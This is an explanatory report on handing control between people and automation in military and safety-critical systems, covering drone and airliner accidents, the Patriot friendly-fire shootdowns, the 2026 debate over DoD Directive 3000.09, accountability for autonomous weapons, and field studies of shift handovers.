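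Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an operations supervisor added to the confusion by calling for a generator reset, which is meant only for an aircraft the crew considers unrecoverable. The crew first planned to crash-land at a forward base. On the supervisor's instructions, the pilot climbed and lowered the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made it less likely to arrive before the battery ran out. They then decided to ditch it near a US vessel and set it to circle there.

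The satellite link failed when the battery died. Nobody had set the emergency mission to send the aircraft back to Africa, so it circled for more than two hours until its fuel ran out. Investigators found that the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting that mission at any time before the link failed. The supervisor was the only person speaking to the recovery crew and the air operations centre, so the people best placed to question the decision to ditch had only the supervisor's account of the problem.

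### Commands that nobody meant to give

In an MQ-9 accident in April 2019, a short circuit in a ground station's console produced a command the crew had not intended. Checking which station has control would not reveal this kind of fault, because the commands come from the right station. The crew has to notice the effect and then suspect its own console, which is difficult when an engine or sensor failure seems more likely.

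The origin of the command is less clear in an accident on 23 June 2025 in Channel Islands Harbor, California. A support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of the harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing overboard the captain, who was rescued and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said a preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer a follow-up question about whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

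*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, adds a partial explanation. A person with direct knowledge blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The person gave the same explanation for a second accident a few weeks later, when one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

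This account comes from one anonymous source and describes both accidents together, so it does not show who or what started the engine in June. After the second accident, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which provided some of the control software. L3Harris defended its product, and the pause does not show the cause either.

Whether an operator or software issued the command would affect the remedy. A guard over the button or a request for confirmation might have prevented the accident if an operator pressed the wrong button, but a command generated by software might have bypassed both. A physical cut-off that isolates the engine during towing would work in either case. It would also give the towing captain some control over a danger that otherwise depends entirely on the person or software able to start the engine remotely.

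### An announced disengagement

The pilots of Air France flight 447 lost control of their aircraft even though an alarm had alerted them that the autopilot had disconnected. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data, and one of the two copilots in the cockpit immediately announced that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the alarm, killing all 228 people on board.

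The pilots knew that the autopilot was off, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, yet they never identified the stall. After losing airspeed data, the flight-control system had also dropped the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Later, about 90 seconds after the alarm, the other copilot announced a takeover and took priority, but the first copilot took it back almost at once without saying anything. The aircraft was already stalled by then, so this confusion made recovery harder but did not start the accident.

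Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes the crash as a handoff to people who were not ready. It quotes Igor Cherepinsky, who led autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitting that when designers don't know how to solve a problem, they return control to a human, even though that person may have no chance of succeeding. He instead proposes automation that stays on for the whole flight, monitors the pilot, and returns a task only when the pilot is ready.

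Without airspeed data, an autopilot cannot fly normally while a pilot gets ready to take over, but it could hold a safe pitch and power setting for a short time. This would have given the crew of flight 447, who knew from the alarm only that the autopilot had disconnected, time to diagnose the problem before anyone had to touch the controls.

### What alerts and displays would have changed

The table gives a rough judgement of what would have helped most in each accident. The judgements are less certain where the crew's beliefs or the exact fault are unknown.

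| Accident | Most useful change | Would a clear alert have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot 593 | An alarm for partial disconnection | Probably, if it had sounded before the bank became steep |
| F-35A, Alaska | A block on ground mode at flying speed | No, because the pilot could not fly in that mode |
| WK031 | A second sensor to confirm touchdown | No, because the aircraft was only 10 to 15 feet up |
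| WK006 | An "on ground" alert next to the height | Probably, because the crew had 57 seconds to abort |
| WK050 | An announcement that the drone was going around | Possibly, if the pilot believed it was still on the ground |
| USS John S. McCain | Acceptance of each transfer by both stations | Probably, if both sailors had understood it |
| MQ-9, 2023 | A display of what the aircraft would do without a link | Only if the crew had also realised it could get back |
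| MQ-9, 2019 | Independent confirmation of critical commands | Unclear |
| Drone boat, 2025 | A physical engine cut-off during towing | Probably not, because the tow captain had little time |
| Air France 447 | Help with diagnosing the stall | No, because the crew had one |

A display has to show who or what currently controls each function. On the Aeroflot flight, the autopilot had lost control of the ailerons but kept its other controls. On the McCain, the captain wanted to transfer control of the throttles to another station and leave steering where it was. In both cases, a single label such as "autopilot on" or "lee helm in control" would not have shown which functions each holder controlled. The display should also show who or what takes over next. In the 2023 MQ-9 accident, "link lost: aircraft will circle here until fuel runs out" would have been far more useful than the name of the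 station in control.

The source of the display's information also matters. The system that wrongly registered WK031's touchdown also sent the crew the report that the aircraft had landed. Repeating that report in larger letters would have made the crew more confident in it. For WK006, an "on ground" label beside a height of 325 feet would have been an obvious contradiction, because the height came from a different sensor.

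Watchkeeper's messages could also contradict the aircraft's behaviour. According to the Defence Safety Authority's description of the system, if a crew had overridden a particular abort and its conditions then occurred, the display showed that the aircraft had aborted the landing even though it was still landing. The Authority also notes that the overrides for ground proximity and altitude deviation were known to be swapped. Crews who regularly see false or mislabelled messages have good reason to trust the next one less.

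Requiring both stations to accept a transfer would probably have prevented the McCain's control gap, because the helmsman would have had to agree to give up the steering. But a strict version of this rule would prevent anyone from taking control from a station that had failed. At Nogales, the pilot was leaving a frozen console, which could not have confirmed the transfer. A safer design would require agreement for normal transfers and allow a takeover in an emergency, with an alarm at every station showing which functions had moved.

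Blocking a dangerous mode change is better than announcing it when the crew has only seconds to respond. The F-35A and both of the earlier Watchkeepers switched to ground behaviour in the air, and a check against airspeed or an independent measure of height could have prevented the switch. But a stricter test for touchdown will sometimes miss a real landing, and the computer may then apply full power at the end of the runway, as WK050's did.

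## Inquiries and legal texts on who is responsible for an engagement

A Watchkeeper drone was wrecked when its software misidentified cloud as the ground. In 2003 the software of Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, twice reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and three coalition airmen died. People gave the orders that led to both Patriot launches, so investigators had to work out how much of the decision to fire was actually theirs.

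### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and got no reply.

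The crew had about a minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported, and their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so broadly that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so it was not independent confirmation of the computer's classification, although it seemed to be.

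The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, and thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

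Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew could not tell from the display whether it was.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence by the crew and that nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules but listed eight contributory factors, most of them the work of people who were not at the battery that night. These factors included the rules themselves, the aircraft's route and the training.

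### An order that fired a missile

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a U.S. Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how commanders tried to get a second look at each target after the loss of the Tornado. Units kept the automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, but they left their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

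In April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director had either forgotten or never known, and the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

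The order handed control from people to software, but the person who gave it thought the decision to fire was still to come. This was a mode error, because the same words would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The director was also away from the consoles where the mode was set.

Accounts of the mistake differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley writes that they were responding to a false missile track, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18. If Hawley is right, no person selected the target that the missile hit.

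An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The board had a point, since Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but a director who didn't know that the order would launch one had little reason to be ready to stop it.

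### Why approval did not settle who decided

The crew in the Tornado case had the authority to fire and the power to hold fire, but almost no information beyond what the computer had already used. They could have corrected the classification only if they had known something the computer did not. The tactical director did not even understand what the order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defense secretary, explained why trusting the software was a poor rule for that war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Some 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

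If there were two million such occasions and the software was wrong only once in a million, it would have produced two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, did hit friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore be using software that was almost never wrong about an aircraft and still have a substantial chance of being wrong when it fired. The operators needed to know how often an engagement was likely to be wrong, but their training had taught them something closer to how rarely the software misidentified an aircraft.

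The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. As an immediate, more restrictive measure, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to be practical, so the change in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

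The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Several requirements bear directly on transfers of control:

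- The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.
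- The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgement and to use the weapon lawfully.

The interface requirements would have applied directly to the order that led to the destruction of the F/A-18. A display at the command post reading "automatic mode: a ready launcher will fire" would have shown which action was the director's and which was the system's. The requirements would have done less to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, who knew what their system would do but were wrong about what it was aiming at.

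The directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this approval operator-supervised weapons that defend manned installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to fit that description. Exempt weapons must still meet the interface requirements.

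Hawley is sceptical of general wording of this kind. Air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Hawley writes that, in practice, officials treated it as satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console. The directive's demand for "appropriate" judgement could be interpreted just as loosely, but a test team can check whether operators know which functions are active.

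The directive also places a duty of care on everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon. Its policy section does not rank these people or provide for a change of crew, so it does not settle how responsibility is divided if one crew authorises an attack and the relieving crew completes it.

### The 2026 revision and the UN talks

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions on the grounds that people routinely confuse the directive's categories. The 90 days ended in early September, so anyone planning a trial will need to check which text is in force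 before citing it.

The order worried some members of Congress. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain. The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive but let it decide more of the details.

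States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles do not identify which person in that chain should be held accountable when control changes hands. The states later gave their expert group until the convention's 2026 review conference to draft elements of a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding.

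### A drone that loses its link before impact

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used attack drones with terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone flying toward a target once the pilot has marked it on the video feed. This is useful because jamming often cuts the radio link near the end of an attack.

Suppose a pilot locks such a drone onto a military truck, and the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from it and flying at 25 metres per second. The drone will hit something 20 seconds later, which is enough time for a person to walk about 30 metres. A civilian could walk up to the truck, or the tracking software could switch from the truck to a passing van.

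The software has been steering the drone since target lock, but the pilot could still call off the attack until the link failed. The pilot may now have the authority to stop the drone but no way to do so.

The directive, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A drone that follows the truck its pilot chose has not selected a target, but if it jumps to the van, it has in effect selected a new one, even though nobody designed it to. Without a link, the drone cannot ask an operator for input, so the directive's rule on exceeding intended limits requires it to end the engagement, which it can do only if it detects that it has switched targets.

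#### The commander answers throughout

In the traditional military view, the commander who ordered or allowed the attack is responsible for the result, whatever happens to the control link. The advantage is that everyone knows in advance who is responsible, so responsibility cannot be lost among operators, programmers and suppliers. A commander who expects to answer for a weapon also has a strong reason to find out how it behaves.

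*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an engagement in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and Ramos authorised them to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the evidence, but opposes letting it make lethal decisions in close ground combat.

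The example shows that a leader can accept responsibility even after being misled by every available source. However, control did not pass to a machine, and Ramos had chosen the action that went wrong. Ramos also considers the sky orderly enough for autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley attributes many of Patriot's problems to the clutter and ambiguity of the lower airspace it defends.

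For the drone, this view works well if a civilian walks up to the truck, because a commander can foresee that people move and accepted the risk by allowing attacks that might continue without a link. It works less well for the van. *Meaningful Human Command* lists the conditions for moral responsibility as freedom to decide, knowledge, capability and reasonable foresight of the consequences. If nobody had told the commander about a tracking fault, the commander would not meet the knowledge condition. The commander might still have to answer to superiors and the public, but much of the blame would belong to whoever tested the software or approved its use.

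#### Advance directives

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes settling who is responsible before anyone releases an autonomous weapon. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what the weapon may do in situations too fast, too slow or too numerous for a person to supervise.

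Most of the work would come before the signature, when commanders would study the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they would not lose concentration over uneventful days. This would give commanders time to deliberate, which nobody has in the last 20 seconds of an attack. The chapter offers a method but does not specify the legal or operational limits that a particular weapon would need.

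A directive for the drone might allow attacks on military vehicles within a marked area for up to 20 seconds after link loss, and require the drone to dive into open ground if the tracked object changed shape. The commander would clearly be responsible for accepting the danger to a passer-by during those 20 seconds. If the tracker switched to the van without detecting the change, the drone would have broken the directive, and the inquiry could investigate the people who had certified the drone.

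The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the people near the truck have agreed to nothing. Instructions also go out of date, as the stored lost-link routes did when they came to lead through terrain. Even a careful directive cannot protect the truck's driver if he or she climbs out to surrender after the link fails, unless the drone can recognise a surrender.

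#### The last person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

The recommended reprimand for Patriot's tactical director closely fits Elish's description. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system and had put the batteries in automatic mode, and its board proposed to punish the person who gave the last order. The Tornado case does not fit, because investigators cleared the crew and disciplined nobody, so institutions can resist the common tendency Elish describes.

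The drone's pilot would be very exposed to blame, because the last human action in the data log would be the pilot's lock, followed by an impact on a van. An investigator who looked no further would conclude that the pilot had attacked a civilian. A fair inquiry would need the video as the pilot saw it, the exact time of the link loss, and evidence of whether an abort command could still have reached the drone. This evidence could also count against the pilot, for instance if it showed that the van had been the marked target all along. Elish's argument is a good reason to collect it, but does not establish who should answer in the pilot's place.

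#### Limits enforced outside the AI

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. If a weapon acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, the commander has to answer for a decision they didn't make.

Oktenli wants a separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI cannot control, to check authority at the moment of action. An enemy who deceived the AI about its targets or permissions would still have to get past this check, which would not depend on the AI's reasoning. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if authorisation did not arrive by then. Low-risk actions such as moving a sensor could go ahead without approval, but a potentially irreversible strike would need a person's explicit consent. The mechanism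 would also check sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless individually can add up to an attack.

Patriot shows the limits of the idea. Launcher standby was a barrier outside the engagement software, and it worked until a person removed it without understanding what would follow. Stopping by default is also risky when the threat is real, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot would have shown if more missiles had come. Requiring consent for each dangerous strike would slow those strikes down, although Oktenli says that autonomy should not slow down to human speed.

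Whether the drone aborts or continues depends on when the pilot's authorisation expires. If it expires when the link is lost, the drone aborts and both the civilian and the van are safe, but the enemy can protect any truck by jamming the link. If the authorisation remains valid for 20 seconds, the drone can continue, and the mechanism becomes a way to enforce an instruction given in advance.

That combination handles the case better than any of the four positions alone. The commander is responsible for the limits, the pilot for the choice of target, and the developers and testers for whether the drone keeps to the limits. If a relief pilot takes over between the lock and the link loss, the record should also show whether the new pilot reviewed the target and confirmed the approval, or just took over a drone already on its way. Otherwise, each pilot could plausibly say that the other decided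 to attack.

### Finding out what fired

All these positions depend on investigators knowing which weapon fired and who or what controlled it. When the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, early commentators blamed automated air defences, but later reports suggested that a crewed Kuwaiti jet had shot them down.

The two explanations call for different inquiries. For an automated battery, investigators would examine the classification criteria, the mode and what the operators could see. For a crewed jet, they would start with how the pilot identified the targets and who had cleared the pilot to fire. Aircrews also misidentify friendly forces. The Defense Science Board recorded a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in 2003, in which a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

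## Field studies of shift handovers in remote-aircraft crews and control rooms

Inquiries and accident reports cover the few changes of control that ended badly. Researchers have to read procedures and watch people at work to learn how crews carry out routine changes. The main evidence on drone crews comes from service manuals and fatigue studies. The most detailed observations of handovers come from other control rooms, and the best data on improving handovers come from hospitals.

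### Relieving a drone crew in flight

An MQ-9 crew changes one seat at a time, and the U.S. Air Force does not let the pilots' briefing and the sensor operators' briefing overlap. Each must cover the weather, fuel, mission objectives, weapons on board, communications, diversion airfields, risks and the set-up of the emergency mission. Squadrons can add items. Crews can brief an item as "standard" if their unit has published it and everyone understands it.

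Faults are written in the maintenance records for both the aircraft and the ground station. When one mission crew relieves another, the incoming pilot in command reads these records, and the outgoing pilot then briefs the new crew on any updates.

The procedure for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, is more detailed. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026) gives the outgoing pilot a list of more than 40 items. Several cover the automation, including the steering mode, any override commands, the lost-link timer, and the plans the aircraft will follow if it loses its link or its engine. The list also includes high terrain, which the incoming pilot didn't know about before the 2009 crash in Afghanistan.

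The incoming pilot has a separate list of actions, such as setting the timer and confirming that stored commands are correct. Checking the stored commands could catch the kind of setting that led to the 2016 crash. The sensor operators' list mostly covers targets and sensors.

RQ-4 pilots must delay a changeover until the aircraft can fly itself for the whole briefing and handover, unless operations require otherwise. If there is already a fault, the relief crew must understand it completely before taking over, and the pilot in command can keep the outgoing crew there to help.

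Some handovers may now involve several aircraft. One operator can control up to three MQ-9s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, so an incoming pilot could have to learn three fuel states and three emergency missions at once.

### When a strike is in progress

The MQ-9's changeover rules do not explicitly forbid a crew change during an attack and leave the decision to the incoming pilot in command. But an attack is a critical phase of flight until the weapon hits, when crews must limit communications to flight-critical information. A full changeover briefing would be hard to fit within that limit. Together, the rules favour keeping the same crew until impact, although the service's tactical manuals, one of which is secret, may be more specific.

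A handover is more likely to cause confusion before the attack begins, when a crew has found a target and obtained approval but is still waiting for a clear shot. The compulsory briefing topics include objectives and weapons but do not specifically mention the status of a strike approval. The Air Force's sample mission briefing includes clearance to engage, release criteria and options for aborting, but units can adapt it. Making those three items compulsory whenever a crew hands over an active target would help prevent the unclear responsibility described earlier.

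### Tired crews and the first minutes after a relief

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) is a study of 28 Predator pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The group supported the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in three daily shifts, which overlapped by half an hour. People could not always leave when their shift ended, because they could be relieved only when the mission allowed it.

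The participants took tests of reaction time and mental arithmetic before and after a shift, and the pilots also flew a simulator. Alertness, mood and performance declined over the shift. Nearly 55 percent of participants potentially met the criteria for a sleep disorder linked to shift work. An outgoing crew may therefore have to brief the incoming crew when it is least able to remember everything.

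The squadron later moved its pilots from weekly to monthly shift rotations and gave them more consecutive days off. About a year after the change, *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reported on a survey of 66 pilots and sensor operators. Fatigue was essentially unchanged, and about 40 percent said they had a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the control station when boredom was high.

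The researchers simulated other schedules but found none that would work better. They blamed a shortage of staff, as the squadron had 6.8 crews per control station instead of the required 12. The survey was voluntary and relied on people's own estimates of their sleep. It is also 20 years old, and the Air Force has since retired the Predator.

Shorter shifts might reduce fatigue, but they would require more handovers. Eight-hour shifts need three reliefs a day for each seat, while four-hour shifts need six. Army drone operators in an earlier study preferred longer turns because they felt these helped them understand the tactical situation better.

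Thompson and colleagues also cite research on air traffic controllers, who performed markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over. In another study, nearly half of controllers' operational errors occurred within 30 minutes of starting at a position. The importance of that figure depends on how long each turn lasted. If every turn lasted an hour, half the errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if the risk never changed, but with two-hour turns, that share would mean an error rate three times as high in the first 30 minutes as in the remaining 90.

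Neither Predator study tested people in the minutes after a relief, so the studies cannot show whether tired crews hand over badly. Both also depended on the squadron's cooperation. Its officers helped plan the first study, which had to fit around combat missions, and its leaders emailed crews about the second. Crews may be less candid about their mistakes when their commanders have helped arrange the research.

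### Handovers in four control rooms

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies in notes from 422 hours of observation and found evidence of 19. The table compares some of the strategies with the drone procedures.

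| Strategy | Where it occurred | Closest drone procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing face to face, with questions | All four settings | A separate briefing for each seat |
| Relief checks the current state independently | All four | The RQ-4 pilot confirms settings |
| Delaying the transfer during a critical activity | All four, usually briefly | The RQ-4 must be able to fly itself; the incoming MQ-9 pilot in command decides |
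| Outgoing person stays to watch | Routine in mission control, rare elsewhere | RQ-4 crews may have to stay during an emergency |
| Explaining the team's views on possible changes of plan | Mission control only | The RQ-4 list covers the aircraft's contingency plans |
| Covering topics in the same order every time | None | The RQ-4 has a standard list |
| Relief repeats information back | None | Not specified in the RQ-4 changeover lists |

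All four settings also had a clear sign that responsibility had passed, such as taking over the seat or the headset. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the outgoing person was ready. A drone station could use a similar physical sign, as long as the crew also checked which console was controlling the aircraft.

Mission control had the most thorough handovers. Controllers wrote a summary of the shift, then worked beside their relief for an hour. They also explained what their team would want if plans changed, such as keeping a leaking power unit off during re-entry. In one exceptional case, they delayed a handover for several hours because they had not yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

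Incoming controllers can also catch mistakes. During 16 shuttle handovers, they asked 75 questions, eight of which were meant to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" They may find it easier to doubt an explanation of a problem because they have not spent hours working with it.

The study does not show which strategies prevented accidents, because Patterson and colleagues did not measure effectiveness. Most of the notes came from research on other subjects, and the railway sample contained only seven shift changes. The researchers also could not match strategies to individual handovers, so nobody could use their data to check whether a missing step led to trouble later.

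### Offshore platforms and fuel depots

Investigators have linked disasters in the process industries to particular shift handovers. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance earlier that day. The resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. The public inquiry found that nobody had told the night shift about the valve's removal at the handover.

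Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over regulating offshore safety after the inquiry, recommends that shifts hand over face to face, use both speech and written records, and share responsibility for the exchange. It advises extra care during maintenance, when the plant is not operating normally, when someone has overridden a safety system, or when one person is much less experienced than the other. Similar conditions make drone handovers risky. For example, if a relief crew had taken over the Watchkeeper shortly before its last approach, they would have needed to know that Master Override was on.

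Poor handover arrangements were also among the problems at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in December 2005 after a tank overflowed. Supervisors had been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. A gauge had also stuck and an independent safety switch had failed, so a better handover briefing alone might not have prevented the explosion.

HSE's recommendations are sensible responses to such accidents, but testing them would require comparing similar sites that did and did not follow them.

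### The I-PASS hospital study

Hospitals have the same problem with unclear responsibility. *Tool*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), identifies uncertainty about who is responsible, or exactly when authority passes, as a major contributor to medical error. For years there was little good evidence on solutions. Most of the 36 studies in a 2013 review described on AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient-safety site, relied only on unvalidated surveys of healthcare staff.

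I-PASS is a structured handover with five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor restates the main points. Starmer and colleagues introduced it for trainee doctors in nine North American paediatric programmes and published the results in 2014. The doctors also received training, role-play practice, and feedback from observers.

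The researchers compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in total.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

TMLT, a medical-liability insurer in Texas, cites the 30 percent reduction in its advice to doctors. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed. However, non-preventable events stayed stable, which is consistent with better handovers being the cause, since they should mainly reduce preventable harm. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine sites. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient, so the improvement did not depend on much longer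 briefings.

The hospitals introduced the script, training and feedback together, so the study cannot show how much the script contributed. It also counted errors per admission, without tracing each one to a particular handover. AHRQ concluded in a later review that I-PASS probably improves patient outcomes, but noted that most of the data come from academic teaching hospitals.

### Learning what the automation will do

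The methods of a good medical handover should work for a drone crew, but the content has to change because a drone, unlike a patient, can switch control modes or begin a stored plan when it loses contact. A relief crew needs to know what the software is doing, what could make it change, and what it would do next.

Good displays can leave more time in a handover to discuss what they don't show. Dispatchers in the ambulance centre didn't normally brief vehicle locations because a map already showed them. They concentrated on errors in the map and on facts it left out, such as a broken stretcher. A drone crew could likewise spend less time reading out the aircraft's position and more on disabled protections, unusual settings, and the reasons for the current plan.

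The relief should also check important settings directly, because the outgoing crew may have misunderstood the automation. If so, even a briefing that accurately reports what they believe would pass on the mistake. Asking the relief to repeat the briefing would not catch it, since both sides would agree on the wrong answer.

The RQ-4 rule has a related weakness. It sensibly puts the changeover in a period when the aircraft can fly itself, but both pilots may then be absorbed in the briefing. The sensor operator, or the pilot who still has control, has to keep watching for any change that would mean the aircraft can no longer fly itself.

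### Checklists and attention

Hospitals improved their results after introducing a standard handover script, whereas handovers in the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues observed had no fixed order and no read-back. One possible reason is that doctors have fewer shared displays and have to convey more by speech. Experienced controllers looking at the same screens can more easily notice when a colleague's account is wrong.

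The case for a handover checklist is strongest when drone crews are tired or when important information is hidden in a menu. After watching an uneventful flight for eight hours, crew members may not remember that they changed the lost-link route in the first hour. A checklist reminds them even if their relief doesn't ask the right question.

But a checklist takes attention away from the vehicle. The pilot in the 2016 crash was working through one when the aircraft began to climb. At an assumed ten seconds per item, the outgoing RQ-4 pilot's list would take more than seven minutes. That may be fine during a quiet cruise, but it is too long if a target is moving or the aircraft is approaching high ground. The list also includes removing the trash, so a hurried pilot cannot tell from it alone which items matter most.

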